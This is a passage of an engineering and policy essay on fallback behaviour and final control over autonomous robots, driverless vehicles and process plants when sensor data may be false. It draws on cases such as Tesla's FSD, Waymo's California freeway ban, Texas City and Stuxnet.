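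According to Sabouri's *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a four-legged robot has to adjust its balance 100 to 1,000 times a second. Sabouri estimates that corrupted sensors can destabilise such a robot in less than 50 milliseconds, while a wheeled robot can usually tolerate more than 500 and then stop where it is. These are broad ratings, and much of the survey's evidence comes from other kinds of robot. Still, 50 milliseconds is far too short for a remote operator to help, so the robot needs a fallback it can carry out on its own.

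What the system should do also depends on its load. A robot carrying a mug could put it down, but *Physical AI* notes that this requires a suitable surface and a feasible way to reach it. A robot supporting a person can't just let go.

A machine may also be unable to reach a safe state because of where it is. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) considers a person remotely driving a vehicle through a construction zone that its automation can't handle. If the connection deteriorates, the vehicle has to rely on that same automation to stop safely in conditions it wasn't designed for. The remote driver should therefore enter the zone only if the vehicle can still reach a safe state without help.

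### A ladder of responses

A full stop is too drastic a response to every doubtful reading. Changes of control should be graduated, stable, reversible and hard to trigger maliciously. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends matching the response to the remaining physical margin. For the yard vehicle, the steps could be:

1. **Re-check.** Compare the satellite position with the wheel speed and the laser scanner over the next few readings.
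2. **Slow down.** Keep the speed low enough to stop within the distance that is still known to be clear.
3. **Restrict the task.** Finish the present move if it is safe, but do not enter areas where people walk.
4. **Ask a human.** Send the evidence to an operator, and keep to the restrictions while waiting.
5. **Stop.** Do this if nobody answers in time or if the remaining sensors are also in doubt.

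The vehicle doesn't have to take these steps in order. If its scanner fails beside a walkway, it should stop at once, without waiting for the software to identify the fault.

The second step can follow directly from the position error. Let *e* be the largest plausible error. A vehicle that appears to have a distance *d* left can count on only *d* − *e*, so its maximum safe speed is

*v* = −*at* + √(*a*²*t*² + 2*a*(*d* − *e*))

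With the same brakes as before and 30 metres apparently left before the walking area, the limits are:

| Largest plausible error | Maximum safe speed |
|---|---|
| 0 metres | 36 km/h |
| 10 metres | 29 km/h |
| 20 metres | 19 km/h |
| 24 metres | 14 km/h |
| 28 metres | 7 km/h |
| 30 metres | 0 km/h |

A vehicle driving at 20 kilometres an hour doesn't have to slow down until the error reaches about 19.5 metres, but beyond that the limit on its speed falls quickly. The last 2 metres of error reduce the limit as much as the first 10. The calculation covers only the distance ahead, and a sideways error of a metre could take the vehicle out of its lane.

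The formula also requires a realistic *e*. If the software assumes an error of 1 metre when the position is wrong by 30, the formula allows a speed of 35 kilometres an hour at the edge of the walking area. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that continuously widens the safety margin as the software's estimate of its uncertainty rises. It has the same weakness, because the margin will be too small if that estimate is too low.

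*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a similar move away from all-or-nothing switching in Simplex systems. If designers underestimate what the simple controller can recover from, the monitor switches to it too early, so some designs replace the single fallback controller with several layers.

### Tests of fallbacks

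*HALO* (Harder, Kulkarni and Behl, 2025) describes a layered fallback on a full-scale driverless race car. The car brakes to a controlled stop if no satellite position arrives for 500 milliseconds, during which it travels 20 metres at 40 metres a second. It also stops if the receiver reports an uncertainty above 35 centimetres. A false position that arrives on time with a small reported uncertainty would trigger neither rule.

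The stop has its own backups. If the program that normally handles it fails, a backup program sets the target speed to zero. If the speed controller has failed too, the backup program sends a moderate braking command directly. If the link to the brakes has also failed, the only option left is to shut off the engine. Harder and colleagues treat an emergency stop that locks the brakes as a last resort, because it could make the car spin at racing speed.

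Their failure analysis also shows why protecting against software faults is not enough. They expected data to be missing or inaccurate at least once a week, but critical programs to crash no more than once a season.

Duvallet's *Fallback* describes how Kodiak AI's driverless trucks always keep ready a second path that ends in a controlled stop at a safe place. In one demonstration, someone cuts a sensor cable in the cab and the truck switches to that path. The company also introduces faults deliberately on a test track and in simulation, but Duvallet gives no success rates. A path planned in advance is useful after a sudden failure such as a cut cable, but it may be unsafe after a slow sensor drift because the software could have planned it from data that was already false.

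Some fallbacks avoid this by using very few sensors. Zheng and colleagues report that a 2020 project validated a "Blind Safe Stop", which uses only wheel speed and steering angle, for cars that have lost all external positioning. Other methods add imaginary obstacles in areas the sensors no longer cover, so that the vehicle drives as if those areas were occupied.

Zheng and colleagues criticise much of this research for assuming that software detects a fault immediately. Real faults are often gradual or ambiguous, so the system may switch to the fallback too late or alternate between it and normal driving. *Diffusion-SAFE* (2025) provides some evidence of how much timing matters, though it did not test deliberately false sensor data. It tested software that takes over from a human driver when the risk becomes too high. The takeover failed in 7% of simulated cases and 13% of tests with physical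 vehicles. The main cause in simulation was switching too late on sharp bends, and sensing delays of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds made this worse in the physical tests.

### Handing over control and taking it back

A request for human help needs the same evidence about suspect sensors as a good alarm, and more. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists the current state, the hazard, the active task, the system's limitations, the available actions and the time left. The yard vehicle might send this:

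"The vehicle is slowing with a loaded container, and its camera shows it in lane 7. Its satellite position is suspect, but its scanner and brakes are working. It will stop in 11 seconds. You can stop it now, hold it at the next junction or let it continue at walking pace."

The operator should then explicitly accept control, and the fallback should keep it until they do. Otherwise the fallback may release control while the operator assumes it is still active. On Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected without any check that the pilots understood the situation. The system should also record who had control, when it changed hands and what information the new controller received.

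Slowing down first gives the operator more time. At 20 kilometres an hour and 30 metres from the walking area, the yard vehicle must start braking to a stop within 3.5 seconds, even if its position reading is correct. If it immediately slows to 2 metres a second, the operator has about 11.5 seconds to answer.

The system also needs a rule for when the fallback gives up control. Without one, a position that hovers around the alarm threshold could make the vehicle stop and start repeatedly. A latched fallback prevents this by staying in control until a separate release condition holds. The race car's fallback, for example, waits for five seconds without a new stop request. That may be enough after a brief loss of signal, but a slow drift could easily stay below the threshold for that long. The yard vehicle could instead wait until its satellite position has agreed with two fixed markers, or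 until a person has inspected the vehicle.

A successful stop doesn't show that the task can resume. *Physical AI* recommends first checking that the area is clear, the load is stable and the goal still makes sense. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that an authorized person or machine must permit the restart, and that the system should limit repeated attempts at automatic recovery.

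### Making a stop hard to trigger

The main objection to cautious fallbacks is that anyone who can make the data look doubtful can halt a fleet or a port. Al-Eryani's results support this objection. A monitor that tracks every plausible state can keep the system safe, but an intruder who can push the system close enough to the limit of safe operation can still force it into its fallback at will. The design then prevents physical harm, but service is lost.

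Lost service can also cause harm. During the San Francisco power cut, stationary robotaxis obstructed emergency services, though nobody had attacked the vehicles. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), sensor faults, radio dead spots, fog and dirty road markings, as well as cyberattacks, can send a vehicle to its minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state it is meant to reach when it can't finish its trip.

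Staged responses limit the disruption a doubtful signal can cause. If interference makes the yard vehicles slow from 20 to 7 kilometres an hour, the port loses a lot of capacity but keeps working. Designers can also allow more time before the system responds to less dangerous failures. The race car stops after half a second without a satellite position, but only after 10 seconds without contact from its team's base station or 25 seconds without data from race control. It can therefore drive through a radio dead zone without stopping. This reply is weaker for a machine that cannot safely slow down or wait.

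To guard against repeated false alarms, a port could limit how often one source can order the whole fleet to stop, and require a second person to confirm another such order within the hour. It should not limit a worker's stop button or a vehicle's own brakes, because the next alarm could be real. A limit on fleet-wide orders could also delay a necessary stop, so it is safe only if each vehicle can still protect the people around it.

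Local recovery shortens the disruption because the vehicle doesn't have to wait in a queue for an operator. A vehicle that can confirm its position from a numbered marker could creep to the next one under scanner protection, check its position again and resume work. This works only if the vehicle can read the markers without relying on the suspect signal. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* similarly recommends that robots keep their own collision avoidance when the network fails, without needing agreement from the rest of the fleet.

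These measures make a stop less damaging, but an outsider may still be able to cause one, so port planners should also choose where vehicles stop. If a vehicle can still move safely, its fallback should be to park clear of ambulance and evacuation routes.

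## Who has the last word over a driverless car or truck?

The driver has final control of a car that only assists its driver, but in a driverless taxi or truck, the vehicle's software usually has final control from moment to moment, and remote staff mostly give advice. Both arrangements cope badly with a sensor that fails unnoticed, because a handover starts only after a person or a program detects a problem.

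### The fallback at Levels 2, 3 and 4

SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 in its standard J3016. For final control, the main difference between the middle levels is who provides the fallback:

- At Level 2, software steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time and is the fallback.
- At Level 3, software does all the driving under certain conditions, such as on a motorway. The person in the driver's seat may look away but has to take over when the software asks.
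- At Level 4, software does the driving and also provides the fallback. If it can't continue, it has to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition without help.

A level applies to a feature rather than a whole car, so the same car may offer Level 3 on a motorway and Level 2 in town. J3016 only assigns roles, so a Level 4 label doesn't show how well the software performs its role.

If a sensor fails unnoticed at Level 2, the driver should still see the road and act. At Level 4, nobody is waiting to help, so the vehicle must detect the failure itself. Level 3 is the most awkward case. Under J3016, the person is expected to respond to a request from the software, or to an obvious failure such as a broken steering rod even without a request. A radar that points a few degrees to one side is not obvious to someone reading a book. The software makes no request because it hasn't detected the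 fault, and the person has no reason to look up.

### A blinded sensor at 60 km/h

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 60 kilometres an hour when low sun blinds its forward camera. A stationary car is 100 metres ahead, six seconds away.

In a Level 2 car, an attentive driver who responds in 2.7 seconds, the average in the takeover experiments, travels 45 metres before braking. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 23 metres, so the car stops with 32 metres to spare. If the driver relies on the car for a warning and it comes two seconds before impact, only 33 metres remain, and the driver must start braking within 0.6 seconds to avoid a collision.

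In a car with Level 2 driver assistance, the driver can override the system by braking, steering or accelerating. This protects people from a false sensor reading but not from a bad command by the driver. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

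A Level 3 car may have to meet UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. The regulation took effect in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 in 2023. If the software detects that the camera can't see, it prompts the driver to take over and must make the prompt more insistent within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no sooner than ten seconds after the first prompt. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

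At a steady 60 kilometres an hour, the car would cover 167 metres in those ten seconds and another 35 while stopping. The stationary car is 100 metres away, so the software has to keep driving safely with its remaining sensors while it waits for the driver. After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre at once.

Regulation 157 also addresses failures that the driver can't notice. The system has to check itself continually, and the manufacturer must have a way to detect weather or light that shortens the sensors' range. A single perception error should not create a hazard, even if no component has failed. The sensors must detect objects at least 46 metres ahead, which is 11 metres more than the car needs to stop at this speed. These requirements are sensible, but the self-check is also software and can find only the kinds of fault its designers anticipated.

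The Level 3 driver can normally override the system with the wheel or the pedals, but the regulation lets the system weaken or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. This is a narrow form of hard protection. If a misaligned radar makes a car two lanes away appear to be in the next lane, the software could resist a swerve that would have been safe.

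In a driverless taxi, the rider usually can't take over. Tesla's Cybercab, which entered commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The agency, which regulates road safety, has opened an audit of how Tesla certified the vehicle.

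| | Level 2 car | Level 3 car under Regulation 157 | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who might notice the blind camera | Driver or software | Software | Software |
| Whose command prevails | The driver's | The driver's, unless the software expects it to cause a collision | Usually the software's |
| If the software detects the fault | It should warn the driver | It asks the driver to take over, then stops if nobody does | It continues on other sensors, slows down or pulls over |
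| If it does not | The driver has to see the danger | It drives on, and the driver may be looking elsewhere | It drives on |

A driverless truck has the same options as the taxi but needs more room. If it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it needs 46 metres to stop from 60 kilometres an hour, not counting the distance it travels while detecting the danger.

Where the vehicle stops also matters. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from its crash reports, so outsiders can't tell whether false sensor data contributed.

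### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA has spent two years investigating a real case of the blinded camera, in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which is Level 2 despite its name. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. A separate program, the degradation detection system, is meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

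NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD failed to recognise the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. The agency counted nine incidents, one of them fatal. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

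Tesla began developing an update to the program in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. By the company's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents.

The nine incidents aren't enough to calculate a crash rate, because nobody has published how far the vehicles with the system, which NHTSA estimated at 2.4 million, drove in glare or fog. The true number of crashes may also be higher, because Tesla described gaps in its data that prevented it from identifying them consistently. But the incidents do show that drivers can't always depend on the warning.

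In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. In the takeover experiments, drivers responded 1.4 seconds later to a purely visual warning than to sound or vibration. At 60 kilometres an hour, a car travels 23 metres in that time, the whole braking distance of the car in the example. The comparison rests on only a few studies, and Tesla may have had a good reason for the change, such as too many false alarms. But a quieter alert needs evidence that drivers still notice it.

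The agency is also examining what Tesla tells its customers. It quotes company posts, including a claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". It suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that visibility was too poor for the system, or that they were responsible for taking over. A Level 2 driver who believes such a post may behave like a Level 3 driver, but without the ten seconds to take over that Regulation 157 normally provides.

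In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it gathers the evidence to close a case or seek a recall. An engineering analysis is not a finding of a defect. The investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The July request contained 24 questions and gave Tesla until 12 August to answer.

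### Remote assistance and remote driving

J3016 distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving, which people often confuse. In remote assistance, a person gives a driverless vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it can't manage, for example by telling it whether a road is closed. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time and has to keep the vehicle on the road.

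Most American companies say they offer only assistance. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that its specialists can't steer, brake or accelerate a truck, and that the truck follows a suggestion only if it can do so safely. If nobody answers a request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

Tesla gives its staff more power. According to Tesla's reply to the senator, they can change a robotaxi's path or destination, move it a short way forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it directly. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and the software then limits them to 10. The software also checks the connection and the vehicle's condition before it accepts any command. At 10 miles an hour, a car moves about 1.3 metres during a delay of 0.3 seconds, so the cap keeps errors from the delay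 small.

Waymo is harder to classify. Its agents can suggest a path around an obstacle, but the car can reject or delay the suggestion. In one of the company's examples, a car waited for a cyclist to pass before following a suggested route. Waymo's reply also describes a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a car stopped in a lane of a fast road to move towards the hard shoulder. The car moves at 2 miles an hour, with the steering held at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training. Using it comes close to remote driving, although it may be the safest option for a car stranded in fast traffic.

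| Company | What remote staff may do | Direct driving | May the vehicle reject it? | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | No | Yes | No figure |
| May Mobility | Suggest a choice or approve one the vehicle proposes | No | Yes | 0.10–0.14 s, 0.5 s at worst |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | Yes | Median 0.15 s from US centres, 0.25 s from abroad |
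| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | No | Yes | 0.33 s at worst |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path or destination, nudge the car | Up to 10 mph | It must grant access first | No figure |

Waymo's roughly 70 agents on duty work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, but only staff in the United States handle collisions and other complex events. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while Tesla's typically do 7.5 hours of active work. None of the seven companies questioned by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey would disclose how often remote staff step in. Waymo did say that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help before an agent answers. That is reassuring about everyday traffic, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining requests the car could not have handled alone.

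In China, Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service, announced a 5G remote driving service in 2020 that lets a person take control of a car in an exceptional emergency. The person's commands then replace the software's. Pony.ai, another Chinese operator, told investors in 2025 that it was aiming for one remote assistant per 30 vehicles by the end of the year. Waymo had about one agent on duty for every 43 vehicles.

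The American companies present letting the vehicle reject advice as a protection. Zoox told the senator that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", but the car can check guidance only against its sensor data. If the sensors are working, the car may detect the danger in wrong advice and refuse it, but if their data is false, the same check could approve a dangerous path or reject a good one. The check can also miss a danger that comes from breaking a traffic rule rather than from a physical obstacle, which may be why a Waymo car followed wrong advice and passed a stopped school bus.

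The vehicle should therefore check a remote assistant's suggestion to move before acting on it. As with the stop button in the container yard, it should obey an order to stop, unless stopping there would be dangerous, such as on a level crossing.

### What the rules require

Germany has written much of this distinction into law. Its Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since July 2021, provided that each has a "technical supervisor" who can remotely switch off the automated driving and authorise manoeuvres. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously.

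If the vehicle can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, it stops in a minimal risk condition, proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor can approve the manoeuvre, but the vehicle must not carry it out if it would endanger people. The supervisor has the last word on stopping and can deactivate the vehicle at any time.

German law also requires the vehicle to report any impairment to the supervisor immediately, and to seek a minimal risk condition if it reaches its technical limits or loses a secure radio link. It should stop in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on, which is a stricter standard than stopping in its lane. The weak point is that the supervisor relies on the vehicle's own data to judge what it proposes. A separate ordinance has allowed remote driving on a trial basis since December 2025, so German law treats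 supervision and remote driving as separate jobs.

| Rules | Who may stop or overrule the vehicle | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Road Traffic Act | The technical supervisor may stop it at any time; the vehicle may reject a dangerous manoeuvre | In force since 2021 |
| Britain, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A "user-in-charge" on board, or a licensed operator if there is none | Passed in May 2024; full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 |
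| California, state law and vehicle department rules | Emergency officials may order a fleet out of an area; the department may restrict a permit | Emergency powers in force since July 2026 |
| China, transport ministry guidelines and city rules | A safety officer on board or, for some vehicles, at a remote site | National guidelines since December 2023 |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | To be settled vehicle by vehicle in the manufacturer's safety case | Not yet in force |

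Britain's Act connects authority with blame more carefully than most laws. While an authorised vehicle drives itself, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way it drives. If the vehicle signals this person to take over, it must give them enough time and keep driving safely in the meantime. The immunity ends when that time runs out, but the vehicle must still cope safely if nobody responds. For a journey with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems.

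This fits the principle that responsibility should not exceed ability only if the vehicle makes the request. A user-in-charge who receives no warning of a misaligned radar should not be blamed for it. The Act is not yet fully in operation, so how British courts would treat a late warning is untested.

California gives specific powers to people outside the company. Since July 2026, an emergency official has been able to send a company an electronic message that closes an area to its vehicles. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. Each driverless vehicle must also have a two-way voice link so that an emergency worker beside it can speak to a remote operator. Police can issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic rule. These powers would have been useful in the San Francisco power cut, though the voice link helps only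 if a remote operator answers.

China relies more on people who are assigned to a few vehicles each. With the city's consent, the transport ministry's guidelines allow a fully automated taxi to have a remote safety officer instead of one on board, but each remote officer may oversee no more than three vehicles. At that ratio, a fleet the size of Waymo's would need about 1,000 officers on duty, although Waymo's agents do a different job.

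Shenzhen has its own city rules, in force since August 2022, which require the driver of a Level 3 or Level 4 car to take over immediately when the system prompts them to or when the car is in a state unsuitable for automated driving. The second condition covers faults that the software has missed, but it can be difficult to meet because the driver may have no way to know about them.

A draft UN regulation on automated driving systems would go beyond the lane keeping that Regulation 157 covers. A UN working party completed the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the June session of the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote. A new UN regulation takes about six months to enter into force after a vote, so this one could not apply before early 2027. The draft relies on a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues with evidence that the system is safe, and on audits,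 tests and reports from vehicles in service. This approach can cover many designs, but it leaves the manufacturer to propose how a particular vehicle should respond when remote staff disagree with its sensor data.

### The California freeway ban

Police officers and road workers also give drivers orders, and two incidents in November 2026 showed that driverless cars do not always follow them. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which police cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold back traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it.

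On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The restriction covers the permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Earlier corrective actions and restrictions had failed to stop the cars from entering construction zones, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets too.

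Waymo paused its freeway service in May, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis that might drive past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Its filing described more than a dozen such incidents. On 20 November the company announced another recall. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) explains that this one covers closed freeway lanes and intersections where an officer or city worker directs traffic by hand. Waymo is correcting the problem with a software update.

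Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that there were no injuries or collisions on Highway 101. It also claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure is relevant to whether the cars should be on the road at all, but it excludes the times a car enters a closed lane without crashing. Road workers rely on the closure to keep traffic out while they stand on the road. Three cars entering the same closure suggests a shared cause, since cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place.

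No source attributes these incidents to corrupted sensors. The cars may have detected the cones and police vehicles but misinterpreted them. For the officer, the result was much the same as if a camera had failed, because the legal authority to stop the car had no effect until the software recognised it. California's new two-minute rule would not have helped, because a traffic break requires a car to slow down within seconds, and at 65 miles an hour it covers 3.5 kilometres in two minutes.

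Companies can't solve this by making their cars obey everyone who waves, because a hand signal is sensor data too and can be false. Hogan asks what should happen if the person directing traffic is not a police officer and waves the car through a red light. The car could slow down or stop for almost anyone who signals it to, where stopping is safe, but require stronger evidence before it follows a signal to break a traffic rule. That evidence might be a marked police vehicle, a notice from the road authority or confirmation from a remote assistant who can see the scene.

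An officer on a freeway can't wait for a remote assistant, so the car itself has to recognise an order to stop. Before lifting the ban, the department wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has set no date for a decision. Until it decides, Waymo may test on California's freeways only with a trained specialist at the wheel.

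## Who has the last word in a factory or process plant?

In a process plant such as a refinery, an automatic shutdown system usually has final control, overriding both the control software and the operator. If it fails, a mechanical device such as a relief valve can still act without any sensor data. Operators may stop the process at any time, but they need permission to prevent the shutdown system from stopping it. Factories similarly allow many people to stop a machine but only a few to switch off its protection.

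### Four layers of protection

Suppose liquid is rising too high in a closed tank. The control software should reduce the flow into the tank. If it doesn't, an alarm sounds and the operator should close the inlet. If the level keeps rising, a separate shutdown system with its own sensors closes a second valve. If pressure builds up anyway, it forces open a spring-loaded relief valve.

| Layer | What it can overrule | What can overrule it |
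|---|---|---|
| Control software | Nothing | The operator and both later layers |
| Alarms and operator | The control software | The shutdown system and the relief valve |
| Independent shutdown system | The control software and the operator | An authorised bypass; the relief valve acts regardless of it |
| Relief valve | Everyone, because it responds only to pressure | Nobody while it is in service; maintenance staff may isolate it under a permit |

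The layers are valuable only if they fail separately. Suppose a false level reading makes the control software overfill the tank once in ten years. The operator misses the alarm one time in ten, and the shutdown system and the relief valve each fail one time in a hundred. If these failures are independent, all the layers fail together about once in a million years. But if the alarm uses the same false reading as the control software, it never sounds, and all the layers fail about once in 100,000 years. If the shutdown system uses that reading too, they all fail about once in 1,000 years.

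*Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report on an accident in Texas City, cites an industry ranking of safeguards by reliability. Passive safeguards, such as keeping less of a dangerous substance on site, rank first, followed by active ones, such as emergency shutdown systems. Operating procedures rank last because they depend on people making correct decisions in time, when they may be tired or busy with something else.

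### Why a bypass needs permission

An operator can press stop alone but normally needs a second person's approval to bypass a shutdown. A mistaken stop usually loses some production, while a mistaken bypass removes a layer of protection that people may later depend on without knowing it is gone. Good procedures also set a time limit on the bypass, keep it visible on the control-room screen and provide a substitute for the missing protection, such as a worker who watches a gauge beside the tank.

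An operator who asks for a bypass may well be right that the sensor is faulty, but the evidence often comes from other instruments on the same screen, which may share the fault. An approver who requires a reading from an independent source is therefore more useful than one who only signs the request.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation sets four conditions for running a machine with a protective device disabled. The mode selector must switch off all other control modes, allow dangerous movements only while someone holds a control, restrict those movements to reduced-risk conditions, and prevent anyone from triggering them by disturbing a sensor. If a machine can't meet all four conditions, it needs other measures that make the work area safe.

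Stopping has its own risks. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board quotes an oil-company guideline that plants are much more likely to go wrong during start-ups and shutdowns than in normal running. Every false shutdown leads to another start-up, so engineers have both safety and financial reasons to avoid them.

### Voting between sensors

Engineers often use several sensors and a voting rule to limit both missed dangers and false shutdowns. Suppose each sensor fails to detect a real danger with probability *p* = 0.01, so that a shutdown system with one sensor misses 1% of dangers. In a one-out-of-two system, either of two sensors can trigger the shutdown, so the system misses a danger only if both fail:

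*p*² = 0.0001, or 0.01%

In a two-out-of-three system, two sensors must agree, so the system misses a danger if at least two fail:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

These sensors vote yes or no on a shutdown, whereas the median of several readings gives the controller a measurement to work with.

Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables all the sensors, such as a blocked pipe or a calibration mistake. This common-cause share is 5% × 1% = 0.05%, and neither voting nor adding more sensors of the same kind can reduce it. The remaining 0.95% is still independent, so the one-out-of-two system misses 0.05% + 0.009%, or about 0.06%, and the two-out-of-three system misses 0.05% + 0.027%, or about 0.08%. Common causes account for 85% of the first figure and 65% of the second.

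For false shutdowns, suppose each sensor wrongly signals danger once in ten years and staff take a day to correct it:

| Arrangement | Dangers missed, independent failures | Dangers missed, 5% common cause | False shutdowns, independent failures | False shutdowns, 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% | Once in 10 years | Once in 10 years |
| One out of two | 0.01% | 0.06% | Once in 5 years | Once in 5 years |
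| Two out of three | 0.03% | 0.08% | Once in 6,000 years | Once in 190 years |
| Two out of two | 1.99% | 1.94% | Once in 18,000 years | Once in 200 years |

Two-out-of-three voting is popular because it misses only slightly more dangers than one-out-of-two and causes far fewer false shutdowns. The long intervals are reassuring only if the 5% common-cause share is realistic, and it could easily be much larger in a plant with poor maintenance.

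The table also shows that the effect of bypassing one of the three sensors depends on how the software counts it. If the software counts it as reporting no danger, the other two must both respond to trigger a shutdown, and the system misses about 2% of dangers, twice as many as with a single sensor. If the software counts it as reporting danger, either of the others can trigger a shutdown, so protection stays strong, but a false shutdown can be expected about once in five years.

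### Texas City: a level that seemed to fall

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit that separated hydrocarbons in a 52-metre tower. The explosions that followed killed 15 people and injured 180. The tower's level instrument measured only a short span within the bottom 2.7 metres. Operators had reported that it was inaccurate, but supervisors postponed the repair until after the start-up because they thought there was too little time.

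The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reconstructed the true level afterwards:

| Time | Level on the screen | True level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 am | 93% of the instrument's range | 20 metres |
| 11:50 am | 88% | 30 metres |
| 12:42 pm | 80% | 43 metres |
| 1:04 pm | 78%, or 2.4 metres | 48 metres |

The operator at the control board expected the level to fall as the tower warmed up, so the false reading looked right. One high-level alarm had been on since the night shift, because crews routinely filled the tower beyond its limit. A second, separate alarm failed to sound, and the operator took this as confirmation of the reading. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to use for several years.

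The operator could have stopped the flow into the tower at any time. At 10:10 am, the screens showed 20,000 barrels a day entering and 4,100 leaving through the bottom valve. Even by those numbers, about 660 barrels an hour were building up, which did not fit with a falling level. But the two flows appeared on separate screens, and neither the software nor the start-up procedure included this calculation, a simple residual test.

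At 12:42 pm, the operator began opening the bottom valve, mainly out of concern that nothing was flowing out. Liquid began to leave at 12:59. Draining the tower was the right kind of action, but the hot liquid leaving it passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed. The contents expanded and spilled over the top at 1:14. The relief valves, which were the mechanical layer, then opened without needing data, as intended, but they sent the liquid to a drum with an open stack that could not contain it. The liquid escaped and formed a flammable cloud.

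The furnace would shut down automatically if too little liquid flowed through it, and operators kept the level in the tower high partly to avoid this. The protection on the furnace therefore encouraged them to run closer to a dangerously high level, for which the tower had no automatic shutdown.

An automatic high-level shutdown might have prevented the accident, but not if it relied on the alarm switch that failed. It would also have interrupted the crews' usual way of starting the unit, so they might have asked to bypass it. BP said afterward that following the procedures would have prevented the accident. The investigators replied that managers had tolerated departures from them in most of the previous 19 start-ups.

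False instrument readings had also misled operators at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, while a tower there filled for several hours. British investigators recommended an automatic device, such as one that shuts off the feed.

### Stuxnet: normal readings from failing machines

Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. According to analyses by the security company Symantec and the engineer Ralph Langner, it altered how the centrifuges ran while operators' screens showed readings recorded during normal operation. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

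The false reading at Texas City conflicted with other numbers in the control room, whereas the displays at Natanz agreed with one another. The Natanz operators could stop the machines but saw no reason on their screens to do so. The same readings would not have triggered an automatic shutdown system either. The best evidence was that centrifuges were breaking more often than usual, but this came after the damage and was also consistent with poor manufacturing.

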